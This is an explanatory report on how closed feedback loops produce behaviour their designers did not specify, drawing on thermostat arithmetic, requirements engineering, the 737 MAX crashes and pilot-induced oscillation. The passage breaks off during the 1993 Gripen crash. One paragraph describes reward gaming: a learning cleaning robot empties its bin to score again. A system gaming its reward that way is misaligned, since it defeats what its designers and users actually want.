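# How closed sensing-and-acting feedback loops produce behaviour beyond designer specification

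## How a sensing-and-acting loop works

In a closed feedback loop, a system's actions change what it senses next, and what it senses determines its next actions. Thermostats, autopilots and driverless cars work this way. So does a software agent that runs a command, reads the output and runs another command in response. The designer usually specifies one part of the loop, the *controller*, which is the rule that turns what the system senses into an action. This rule can be written by hand or learned from data. Everything else in the loop, from the motors to the weather, also affects how the system behaves.

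### A heated room

The usual first example of a feedback loop is a house with a furnace and a thermostat. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, uses it to name the parts. The *sensor* is the thermometer inside the thermostat. The controller compares the thermometer's reading with the *setpoint*, the temperature the occupant has chosen, and turns the furnace on or off. The furnace is the *actuator*, the device that can change the temperature. The furnace and house together are the *plant*, the engineering term for whatever the controller acts on. A *disturbance* is an influence on the plant that the controller does not command, such as the cold outside drawing heat through the walls.

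Suppose the setpoint is 65 °F and the outside air is 50 °F. The thermostat reads the room temperature every five minutes. It turns the furnace on at 64 °F or below, turns it off at 66 °F or above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. In five minutes, a running furnace warms the room by 2 °F, while heat loss through the walls cools it by 4% of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures.

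Start the room at 63 °F. The furnace comes on and adds 2 °F, the walls lose 4% of 13 °F, or about 0.5 °F, and the next reading is 64.5 °F. The one after that is 65.9 °F, just short of the upper limit, so the furnace burns for another five minutes and the room reaches 67.3 °F before the thermostat turns it off. Then the room cools by roughly 0.6 °F per reading until it falls below 64 °F. The switching goes on like this:

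| Minute | Room (°F) | Furnace turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | on |
| 15 | 67.3 | off |
| 45 | 63.5 | on |
| 55 | 66.4 | off |
| 75 | 63.9 | on |
| 85 | 66.7 | off |
| 110 | 63.6 | on |

The room's temperature swings between about 63.5 and 67 °F instead of settling at 65 °F. After the start, each full swing takes roughly half an hour. Neither the half hour nor the 67 °F is in the thermostat's rule. Both come from the power of the furnace, how well the walls hold heat, and the time between readings.

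If the outside temperature drops to 10 °F, the same thermostat with the same settings no longer makes the room temperature swing. At 65 °F, the room would lose 2.2 °F through its walls every five minutes, which is more than the furnace supplies. The furnace therefore runs continuously, and the room settles at a steady 60 °F, where heat gain and loss balance.

### The loop as one equation

Three short equations describe any loop of this sort. Write x for the *state*, meaning the quantities that, together with future inputs, fix how the system will evolve. Write u for the action, y for the measurement, w for the disturbance, and x′ for the state one step later. Then

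x′ = f(x, u, w)

y = h(x)

u = π(y)

where f describes the plant, h the sensor and π the controller, which people who work on learning systems call the *policy*. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes robots with nearly the same equations for plant and sensor, plus a noise term in the measurement.

In the heated room, the state has two parts, the temperature T and the position of the furnace switch, because temperature alone doesn't determine the next reading. The room is at 64.5 °F at both minute 5 and minute 70, but the next reading is 65.9 °F in the first case, when the furnace is on, and 63.9 °F in the second, when it is off. The controller therefore uses both quantities. The plant's equation for the temperature is T′ = T + 2u − 0.04(T − w), where u is 1 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off, and w is the outside temperature.

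Put the measurement into the controller, and the controller into the plant, and the three equations become one:

x′ = f(x, π(h(x)), w)

The action no longer appears as a separate quantity. The new system runs by itself, subject only to the disturbance, and π is one part of it. The same π combined with a different f gives a different system. For example, in a draughtier house that loses 15% of the temperature difference every five minutes instead of 4%, the same thermostat on the same 50 °F day ends up running the furnace continuously, and the room settles near 63 °F.

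Krishnan and Deka (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Koopman Representations for Parameterized Closed-Loop Systems*, make the same substitution for controllers with adjustable settings. They point out that each setting yields its own closed-loop system, and that there is generally no formula for the path that system takes. To score one setting exactly, an engineer has to run the plant or a simulator under it for many steps, then start again for the next setting. They propose replacing these runs with a learned predictor that takes less work.

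Some facts do follow from π alone. The furnace never stays on after a reading of 66 °F, in any house and any weather. But π specifies only which action follows each reading. It doesn't by itself determine which readings will occur, and those are what the occupant cares about. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, each variable in a feedback system is both a cause and an effect. The room's temperature drives the furnace and the furnace drives the temperature, so neither half of the loop explains the outcome by itself.

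### Open loops

A loop is *open* when the system acts but the consequences do not come back as input. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, give the toaster as the classic case. Its user sets a timer from experience, and nothing in the machine compares the colour of the toast with the colour the user wants, so fresh and stale bread come out different. A user who watches the toast and stops the machine at the right moment closes the loop.

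*Physical AI* recommends open-loop action where conditions repeat reliably, where no measurement is available, or where the movement is over before a sensor could help. Many machines combine open-loop action with feedback. For example, a power station's operators know the daily pattern of electricity demand, so the boiler controller can raise the steam flow before the evening rise and use feedback to correct any forecast error.

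The same distinction applies to tests. If an engineer feeds recorded sensor readings to a controller and checks each action, the test is open-loop, because the actions don't affect later readings. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) explains why this matters even for simple machinery. A new controller is meant to change how the system behaves, so engineers collect their data under one set of conditions and judge the controller under another. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) found that, in simulated robot-arm tasks, learned policies that discount a faulty position reading on recorded states lose at least part of that protection when they drive the arm themselves.

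### Some vocabulary

Feedback is *negative* when the response opposes the deviation that caused it, as when a warm room turns the furnace off. It is *positive* when the response adds to the deviation. The New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) gives the example of rabbits, where more parents produce more young, which then become parents themselves. Reversing a single connection can turn one kind of feedback into the other. A thermostat wired backwards turns the furnace on above 66 °F and off below 64 °F. On the 50 °F day, a room that starts at 70 °F then climbs towards 100 °F, while one that starts at 60 °F cools towards 50 °F.

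*Gain* is how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. A cruise control that opens the throttle ten degrees for each mile per hour below the set speed has ten times the gain of one that opens it one degree.

*Delay* is the time between a change and the response to it. The heated room rose to 67.3 °F, past its limit of 66 °F, because up to five minutes could pass before the thermostat's next reading.

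*Stability* is the property that small disturbances stay small or die out. In the room on the 10 °F day, if an open door cools the air by one degree, the deviation is about 0.6 °F an hour after someone shuts the door, and it keeps shrinking. Krishnan and Deka distinguish stability from balance, since a system can be balanced without being stable. A broomstick standing exactly upright on a motionless palm is in balance, but the slightest push brings it down unless the hand makes the right movements.

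An *attractor* is a state or repeating pattern that a loop settles into from many starting points. The 60 °F that the room settles at on the very cold day is an attractor. The backwards thermostat has two, near 50 °F and 100 °F, and the starting temperature determines which one the room approaches.

A *limit cycle* is an attractor that is a self-sustaining oscillation. The half-hourly temperature swing around 65 °F is a limit cycle because, if someone airs the room for ten minutes, the temperature soon returns to the same swing.

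### Why engineers close loops

Feedback needs sensors and adds new ways to fail, but Bitmead lists three reasons to use it that every introductory course teaches. Feedback can stabilise an unstable system, reduce the effect of outside disturbances, and make the result less sensitive to changes in the system being controlled.

The benefit is easy to calculate for a cruise control, and the numbers here are Pearson's. Near 65 mph, one degree of throttle changes a car's speed by 10 mph, and each percent of uphill gradient takes off 5 mph. With u for the throttle angle and w for the gradient, the speed is

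y = 10u − 5w

An open-loop controller does not use the speedometer. It divides the desired speed r, here 65 mph, by ten and holds the throttle at 6.5 degrees. On a level road the car does exactly 65 mph. On a 1% slope it does 60 mph, and the 5 mph error lasts until the slope ends.

A feedback controller sets the throttle from the measured error instead, u = 10(r − y). Substitution gives

y = 100(r − y) − 5w

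101y = 100r − 5w

y = (100/101)r − (5/101)w

The same slope now costs 5/101 mph, or about 0.05 mph. Feedback has cut the effect of the hill by a factor of 101.

The controller contains no term for hills. A headwind that would slow the open-loop car by 5 mph also slows this car by only 0.05 mph, as does a roof box or a soft tyre of equal effect. A weakened engine has a similarly small effect. If a degree of throttle yields 9 mph instead of 10, the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph on the flat, while the feedback car loses 0.07 mph. The designer did not have to list these problems in advance, because each one affects the speed, which the controller measures. NECSI makes the same argument about the thermostat. A device that worked from causes would have to measure the sunlight through the windows and many other things, and measuring the temperature is much simpler.

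Even on level ground, the feedback car stays below its target speed, at 64.4 mph. This controller opens the throttle only in proportion to the error, so some error has to remain to keep the throttle open. Engineers usually remove this error with *integral action*, which adds up the error over time and keeps adjusting the throttle until the error is gone.

Two limits matter more. The first is that the sum leaves out the car's delay in responding. In a real car, raising the gain to shrink the error further eventually makes the response worse, and can cause the kind of runaway feedback that makes a public-address system squeal. The second is that feedback corrects errors only in the quantity the sensor measures. The textbook describes one author's renovated kitchen, where the new ovens stand against a wall with the thermostat on its other side. When dinner bakes on a cold day, the ovens warm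 the thermostat and the furnace stays off, so the study gets cold even though every component works correctly.

### From governors to autonomous machines

Feedback devices are much older than the theory of feedback. Float valves regulated water clocks in antiquity, Cornelis Drebbel built a self-regulating egg incubator around 1620, and James Watt's workshop fitted the steam engine with a spinning-ball governor around 1788, which opened the steam valve when the engine slowed. According to SFI Press' *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the new step in the 1940s was to apply the idea to animals and people.

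*Cybernetics* (1948), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, made famous the idea that voluntary movement is controlled by feedback. Wiener traces the idea to his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns with the engineer Julian Bigelow. A human gunner was part of the aiming system, so they needed a description of the gunner that would fit into the mathematics of the machine. When someone picks up a pencil, the movement reduces, moment by moment, the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up, without the person commanding particular muscles.

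Wiener and Bigelow could test this idea. Engineers already knew that too forceful a correction makes a ship's steering engine swing from side to side, so a person with the same fault should overshoot and oscillate when reaching for something. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any such illness existed, and he immediately named purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener counted this as a significant confirmation. The match is striking, but similar symptoms do not by themselves establish the mechanism. The lasting result was the broader claim that some of the nervous system's most characteristic activities are "circular processes", which run out through the muscles and back in through the senses, so an account of the brain alone leaves out half of the process.

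Computer scientists later adopted the same principle. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), Nilsson designed programs for mobile robots that continuously re-evaluate all their conditions, because actions sometimes misfire and outside events change the world unexpectedly. Among control engineers, Panos Antsaklis and a co-author argued in *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy* (2018) that autonomous systems evolve from control systems as engineers add functions to them. Baker, Wojcik and Phillips build on that view in *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) and propose an outer loop of autonomy around every control loop in a spacecraft.

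Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, defines autonomy as the ability to reach a set of goals under a set of uncertainties without outside help, and concludes that every autonomous system is a control system. This follows easily because Antsaklis uses "control system" in the widest possible sense. The paper's more substantive point is that a designer with complete knowledge of the plant and all disturbances could work out every action beforehand and run the machine open-loop. Designers close the loop because they lack that knowledge, which also limits how well they can predict what the loop will do once it runs.

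Bitmead's essay opens with a warning from the control theorist Karl Åström: "The cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given." Specifying the controller does not fully determine how the plant, the system being controlled, will behave. Someone who knows every threshold in a thermostat's rule still cannot tell from the rule alone whether the room will swing around 65 °F or stay at 60 °F with the furnace running.

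## What counts as behaviour beyond a specification

Whether a heating system that lets a room swing between 63.5 and 67 °F is working properly depends on what the occupant wanted, which is not in the thermostat's rule. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, separates three things designers have to track: what people want to happen, what the machine must do, and what must be true of the surroundings for the machine's actions to have the desired result. This scheme also gives "behaviour beyond specification" an exact meaning.

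### The zoo turnstile

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, explain the scheme with the entrance to a zoo. A visitor drops a coin into a slot and pushes a barrier halfway, and the barrier then turns by itself and nudges the visitor inside. A small computer can lock and unlock the barrier. The zoo wants entries never to outnumber payments.

That wish is the *requirement*, R. The computer cannot carry it out directly because it detects only coins and pushes, not visitors entering. A *specification*, S, must use events the machine can detect and actions it can take, and its conditions can depend only on what has already happened. One specification that would work here is to keep the barrier locked whenever there have been as many pushes as coins, and unlocked otherwise.

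Two facts about the turnstile connect this rule to the zoo's wish. Nobody can push the barrier to halfway while it is locked, and pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push. The lock keeps pushes from exceeding coins, and the alternation keeps entries from exceeding pushes, so

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The alternation also gives the computer time to lock the barrier, because the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through.

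Facts of this sort are *environment assumptions*, W. The general form of the argument is

W, S ⊨ R

which means that R is true in every situation where W is true and the machine does what S requires. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on Zave and Jackson's later work, defines statements like W as describing the environment "without or in spite of the machine". R and S are both wishes, but S is one that a programmer can implement directly. The zoo's wish concerns visitors and money, not software, and Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

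In the loop equations, S is a statement about the controller π. W is a statement about the plant f, the sensor h, the disturbances w and the starting state. R is a statement about the path of the state x over time, which depends on all of these.

### Faults, false assumptions and missing requirements

If W and S together imply R but R fails, then either the controller violated S or W was false.

When the controller violates S, the result is an *ordinary fault*, as when the turnstile software miscounts coins or an electrician wires the thermostat backwards.

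When the controller meets S but W is false, the cause is a *false assumption*. A visitor who vaults the barrier enters without pushing it, which better coin counting would not have prevented. The thermostat warmed by the kitchen ovens is another example, because its reading no longer reflected the temperature of the study.

W, S and R can also all hold while something happens that R never covered. This is a *missing requirement*. Suppose a teacher pays for thirty children and a stranger slips in ahead of the last child. Entries still do not exceed payments, and the barrier correctly locks with the child outside. Robotaxis honking at one another in their own car park are probably a real case.

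In this report, behaviour is beyond specification when it comes from a false assumption or a missing requirement, rather than from an ordinary fault.

A failure caused by the designer's bad reasoning also belongs with the false assumptions, even though W and S may both be true when R fails. Suppose the thermostat's designer required the heated room to stay between 64 and 66 °F. The furnace, the walls and the five-minute readings are all as the designer believed, and the thermostat follows its rule, but the room still reaches 67.3 °F. The designer's false assumption was that this thermostat would hold this house within those limits. This mistake is easy to make with feedback loops, because a designer can know every part correctly and still not have worked out what the parts do together.

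A guarantee proved for a mathematical model applies to the real machine only if the assumptions behind it hold. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on software-controlled physical systems. They found that the papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified and rarely stated those about neural networks. Everyday engineering is probably no more careful than research that aims to guarantee something.

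Requirements can also be imprecise or incomplete. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context, the operating mode and how to treat uncertainty. A well-formed translation of such a phrase into formal logic can still omit an important exception.

In learned controllers, a fault can be hard to distinguish from a false assumption. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, tested a simulated car that brakes when a trained image detector finds a pedestrian. They varied the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, as well as the weather. The cases where the car failed included small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. If S is "detect every pedestrian", each miss is an ordinary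 fault. If S is "run this trained network", the car met S, but the assumption that training had prepared the network for small children was false. Both readings are possible because nobody wrote a rule for each image. Developers therefore need to decide what S is before the test, or they could relabel any fault as a false assumption afterwards.

Developers also need to specify the conditions in which the car is supposed to work. Bennaceur and colleagues separate failures within those conditions from failures outside them, and treat extreme fog as a sign that the developers had not defined the limits clearly enough. The remedy can be to change the system, restate the requirement or narrow the conditions of use. Narrowing the conditions makes the argument that the car meets its requirement valid again, but does not improve how the car performs in fog.

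### Randomness, coding errors and gamed rewards

Behaviour beyond specification need not be random, as the heated room shows when it overshoots its limit. Conversely, a robot vacuum cleaner designed to turn by a random angle at each wall is following its specification, even though nobody can predict its route.

A coding error that makes a program depart from the specification S is an ordinary fault, and correcting the code removes it, but a false assumption remains even when the code is correct.

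*Reward gaming* is a different problem, in which a system that learns or searches for a high score finds an unwanted way to get one. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up might empty its bin onto the floor and start again. The target is wrong because the designers scored something other than what they wanted. A thermostat has no score to game, but it still makes a room's temperature swing. Reward gaming can also occur without a feedback loop, in a program that only ranks designs on paper. It overlaps with behaviour beyond a specification when the reward omits something people care about, since that is one way to miss a requirement.

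### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to pitch the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. Boeing designed MCAS to keep the handling consistent with that of earlier 737s, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. R included both this consistency and the requirement that pilots be able to keep control.

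The original rule, S, appears in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted. When the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If they did and the measured angle was still above the threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS.

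With a working sensor, the loop corrects itself because lowering the nose reduces the measured angle of attack, and MCAS then withdraws its command. On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one throughout the flight. Lowering the nose did not clear the high reading, so MCAS kept repeating the command. The pilots could stop each nose-down push with their trim switches, but doing so also started the five-second wait for the next one.

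After two such exchanges, the flaps were out for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. Once the flaps were back in, MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few commands, which they countered only in part. The rule does not specify how many times to push the nose down, and the number resulted from the rule, the bad reading and the pilots' corrections together.

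The aircraft's previous flight had the same sensor error and the same software, but a different crew. After several exchanges, the captain disconnected the electric trim with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. Two flights are not a controlled experiment, but they show that the software and the sensor error alone did not determine the outcome.

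On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor read about 59° higher than the right. The captain partly countered MCAS's first nose-down push and fully countered the second. The flight data suggest the crew then used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests the electric trim was on again. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

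Two assumptions in W failed. The first was that the measured angle of attack was close to the real one. In its safety assessment, Boeing also considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and here it relied on a second assumption, about the pilots. It assumed they would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, re-trim at once, and follow the procedures they had memorised. On this basis, Boeing rated mistaken activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match the assumptions on any of the three flights, including the one that landed.

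Boeing had checked the assumption in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The simulated failure turned the trim wheel, made the control column heavier and lowered the nose. Because the test began at the stabiliser, partway round the loop, it left out the other effects of a bad angle-of-attack sensor, such as the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

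Boeing also expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they had a procedure for. But MCAS acted intermittently. Its first push lasted about ten seconds on each flight, and it paused whenever the pilots trimmed.

According to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, concluded that the assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were still incorrect. They added that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond. Their final report lists nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), so the false assumptions do not fully explain the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board did not blame the crews either, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that its recommendations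 did not analyse the pilots' actions.

In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) named two safety issues in the design of MCAS: its use of a single angle-of-attack sensor, and the reset that generated repeated commands. Both were features of S, which the software carried out. If the rule had compared the two sensors, or allowed only one push, safety would have depended on fewer assumptions.

An international panel also faulted the certification process. It found that the FAA had an inadequate awareness of how MCAS worked and that Boeing employees doing certification work had faced "undue pressures", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel also found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. These were failures in checking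 whether W was true and whether W and S implied R. Classing the crashes as behaviour beyond specification does not excuse Boeing, which chose both the rule and the assumptions, or the FAA, which approved them.

### Emergence and surprise

Researchers often call unplanned behaviour *emergent*. In 1999, Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère proposed a test for when an artificial system deserves the label. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, restate its three conditions and apply them to robots:

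1. *Design.* The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
2. *Observation.* An observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's overall behaviour in a different language, L2.
3. *Surprise.* The observer finds it hard to see how the interactions in L1 cause the behaviour in L2.

In a thought experiment, an engineer builds an office mail cart that follows a painted line. The engineer understands the geometry and expects the cart to do exactly what the client ordered, so the cart fails the test. The same engineer then uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that collects 72% of the litter on an office floor. This robot passes because the engineer knows its sensors and motors but cannot explain how it does so well. Braitenberg's vehicles, simple carts with sensors wired to their motors, would pass the test for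 many people seeing them for the first time.

Surprise is a problematic test because it depends on the observer and can fade. Ronald and Sipper admit that people are easily surprised, so they ask how much effort it takes to get from L1 to L2. They also accept that emergence can subside as engineers gain experience with a method. By this test, the heated room's swing is emergent to a newcomer until they work through the table of temperatures, even though the room itself hasn't changed.

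The definition in terms of W, S and R does not depend on surprise. An engineer who has studied MCAS can now predict each push, but the sensor reading was still wrong and the crews still did not respond as Boeing assumed. Behaviour can also be surprising while staying within specification. Ronald and Sipper count a neural network that classifies unfamiliar handwriting as emergent, although that is what its designers want it to do.

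W and R do depend on people in another way, since they are what people assumed and wanted. If nobody wrote them down, investigators have to reconstruct them and may disagree about what they were. But their dispute is about evidence, which documents can help resolve.

The test of emergence still has a practical use. Ronald and Sipper suggest that companies should more strictly review the testing of products that contain emergent technology. This is good advice, because a designer who cannot trace how the parts produce the behaviour will struggle to list the assumptions that the behaviour depends on.

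### Laws in the design and paths in the world

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) take a position that seems to rule out behaviour beyond a specification. They argue that if a designer has fully specified a system, and the system cannot rebuild itself by its own activity, it can follow only the laws in its design, however adaptive or lifelike it looks. A robot may learn from experience, but its designer has also fixed how it can learn, so at some point it will reach a limit imposed from outside.

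Di Paolo and Iizuka contrast such machines with organisms. A living thing's metabolism continually rebuilds the body that carries it out, and its processes would run down without one another. They reserve *autonomy*, in the strong sense, for systems that sustain themselves in this way. They do not think artificial autonomy is impossible, but a designer would have to set up the conditions for such a system to form itself. On this view, MCAS followed Boeing's rule throughout, so it is unclear in what sense its behaviour could have gone beyond its specification.

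In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon considered an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is full of turns and detours and would be hard to describe. Simon argued that the ant itself may be quite simple, and that the complexity of its path mostly reflects the complexity of the beach.

Suppose an engineer builds a robot ant whose only rule is to step towards the nest if the way is clear, and otherwise to turn left until it can take a step. The ant walks in a straight line on flat sand, but on rippled sand the same rule produces a crooked path that the engineer could not have drawn without a map of the ripples.

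Suppose a U-shaped ridge lies in the way, with its open side facing the robot. The robot walks in, meets the far wall and turns left along it until it reaches the corner. There it turns left again and takes a step away from the nest. The way to the nest is now clear for one step, so it steps toward the nest, meets the wall and repeats the same moves until its battery runs out. It has followed its rule at every step, but the engineer wrongly assumed that the beach had no ridges of this shape.

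Di Paolo and Iizuka are right that the robot never makes a law of its own. Even so, its path depends on the beach as well as the rule, so the engineer alone did not determine it. They accept this when they describe how simple robots perform robustly because their mechanisms interact with their bodies and surroundings. They object to calling such a machine autonomous, but behaviour beyond specification doesn't require autonomy in their sense. Nor is such behaviour evidence of autonomy, since a robot stuck behind a ridge has not acquired a goal of its own.

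The ridges on Simon's beach stay where they are whatever the ant does, so the engineer could trace the ant's whole path in advance with a good enough map. In the 737's cockpit, by contrast, the pilots reacted to MCAS, and their reactions determined when it would act again. To predict that exchange, Boeing needed to know how crews would respond to repeated nose-down pushes while several alarms were going off, but its simulator tests had left out the alarms.

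## Instability from strong or delayed correction

On the 737 MAX flights, MCAS was correcting an error that did not exist. A loop can also go wrong when the error is real, the measurement is accurate and the correction is in the right direction. The cruise-control calculation left out the car's delay in responding. With a delay, a rule that should shrink the error can enlarge it.

### Acting on an old measurement

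Let e(t) be the error at step t, and suppose a controller subtracts k times the error at every step:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

Subtracting k times the error at each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error dies out if k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1 it disappears in one step. Between 1 and 2, every correction overshoots but leaves a smaller error on the other side. Above 2, each correction overshoots so far that the error grows.

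Now give the same controller a measurement that is one step old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

Substituting a solution in which each step multiplies the error by a fixed number z gives z² − z + k = 0. When k is above ¼, the two solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √k per step. The swings shrink only if k is below 1, so the delay halves the range of gains for which the error dies out.

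The table shows both rules with k = 1.2. The error is zero until step 0, when something pushes it to 1.

| Step | Error, current measurement | Error, measurement one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −1.16 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −2.55 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

In the right-hand column, the problem starts at step 2. The error has already crossed zero, but the controller is still using the reading of 1.00 from step 1, so it subtracts another 1.2.

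For a controller that acts continuously, with a delay of τ seconds, the corresponding equation is

dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

If a loop corrects an error x at a rate of k (the gain) times the value x had a time τ earlier, it is stable only when kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. Any positive k would be stable if there were no delay. Exactly at the limit, x oscillates steadily with a period of four times the delay. The correction is then based on a value of x from a quarter of a cycle earlier, so it is strongest just as x reaches zero and pushes x past it. Doubling the delay halves the maximum stable gain, and this applies equally to a person who corrects a machine using delayed reports.

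### Actuators at their limits

Real oscillations do not grow indefinitely, because actuators have limited output. Suppose the controller with the old measurement and k = 1.2 cannot change the error by more than 1 per step. Starting from 1, the error goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats. An error that starts at 0.1 grows into this cycle, and one that starts at 5 shrinks into it, so it is a limit cycle.

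This kind of limit, which engineers call *saturation*, lowers the effective gain. In the cycle, an error of 1 gets a correction of 1 instead of 1.2, as it would from a controller with k = 1, the boundary between shrinking and growing swings. Larger swings shrink because their corrections are proportionally weaker, while smaller ones get the full gain and grow.

This relatively mild outcome depends on a plant that stays where it is when nothing pushes it. A broomstick balanced on a palm falls over, and if it leans too far, even the fastest possible hand movement can't bring it back. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) listed among three basic facts about unstable plants that feedback with limited actuators can stabilise them only within a certain region. The printed version, Stein (2003), includes a simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft that was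 unstable without its computers. The simulated aircraft followed small commands, though it overshot by about 100%. As the commands grew, its control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a very small further increase made the aircraft diverge.

A limit on an actuator's speed, called a *rate limit*, is worse than a limit on its force or travel because it also adds delay. *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) shows this delay using a simple model of an aircraft control surface that can turn at up to 40° per second. The command is a smooth wave with a period of about 1.26 seconds. The first three rows below use Klyde's test cases, and the last applies the same model to a larger command.

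| Commanded swing | Peak speed needed | Delay of the surface |
|---|---|---|
| ±5° | 25°/s | 0.05 s |
| ±9° | 45°/s | about 0.05 s |
| ±15° | 75°/s | about 0.12 s |
| ±30° | 150°/s | about 0.23 s |

For commands up to ±9°, the surface follows closely. At ±15° it moves at full speed nearly all the time, tracing a triangular wave, and reverses only when it meets the command coming back. The two longer delays follow from the geometry of that triangle. The aircraft therefore responds more slowly to hard stick movements than to gentle ones, and a pilot who moves the stick hard is probably doing so because something has gone wrong.

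### Pilot-induced oscillation

A *pilot-induced oscillation*, or PIO, is a sustained or uncontrollable oscillation that results from the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft. Klyde adds that the pilot's movements and the aircraft's response must be about half a cycle apart, and that the swings must be large enough to affect the task. Student pilots often bob up and down once or twice on landing, but this is ordinary overcontrol rather than a PIO, because the pilot is driving the oscillation and not reacting to it.

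Pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) probably affected the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft, which was unstable in pitch. Klyde considers PIOs that involve rate limiting the most common severe kind today. Rate limiting can trigger a PIO or result from one, and severe rate limiting sometimes occurs without any PIO.

Despite its name, a pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) need not be the pilot's fault. The pilot sees the nose rise, moves the stick, and sees the nose move in response, so the pilot's reaction time and strength of response affect the loop's stability as much as any parameter in the control software. Both vary between people and situations.

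#### The Gripen crashes

The JAS 39 Gripen is a Swedish fighter that is aerodynamically unstable by design, which makes it more manoeuvrable. A computer constantly adjusts the control surfaces, both to keep the aircraft steady and to carry out the pilot's commands.

On 2 February 1989, a prototype JAS jet began to pitch up and down as it was landing, and the swings grew until it hit the runway. According to Aerogrammet's *Okontrollerbar tippsvängning orsakade JAS-haveriet* (1989), an article in an aerospace company's staff newsletter, Sweden's accident investigation board, SHK, concluded that the pilot's stick movements had exceeded the values the designers had assumed, which took the control system beyond its stability margins. The article adds that the manufacturers found the software unsuitable for pitch control at low speed and found that it had delayed the pilot's commands until they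 were out of step with the aircraft's motion. Stein cites press reports that the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their rate limits. Early in the investigation, the chief investigator saw no sign of a mistake by the pilot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project*.

Engineers redesigned the software, but on 8 August 1993 the same pilot lost control again while flying the first production Gripen in a display over central Stockholm. SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) reconstructs the crash from the flight recorders.

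The pilot was finishing a slow left turn at an average angle of attack of 21.7°, above the display's limit of 20°. Above 20° the software switches off its automatic roll trim, as designed, so he had to hold the stick 2° to the right to keep the bank steady. To level the wings, he moved the stick further right by about as much as he had in practice. Because it was already to the right, this movement reached the maximum roll command, and the roll acceleration was about 25% higher than in practice. The large command also activated a software function that keeps the control surfaces from reaching the ends of their travel. As a side effect, the nose briefly failed to drop when the pilot pushed the stick forward, so he pushed further.

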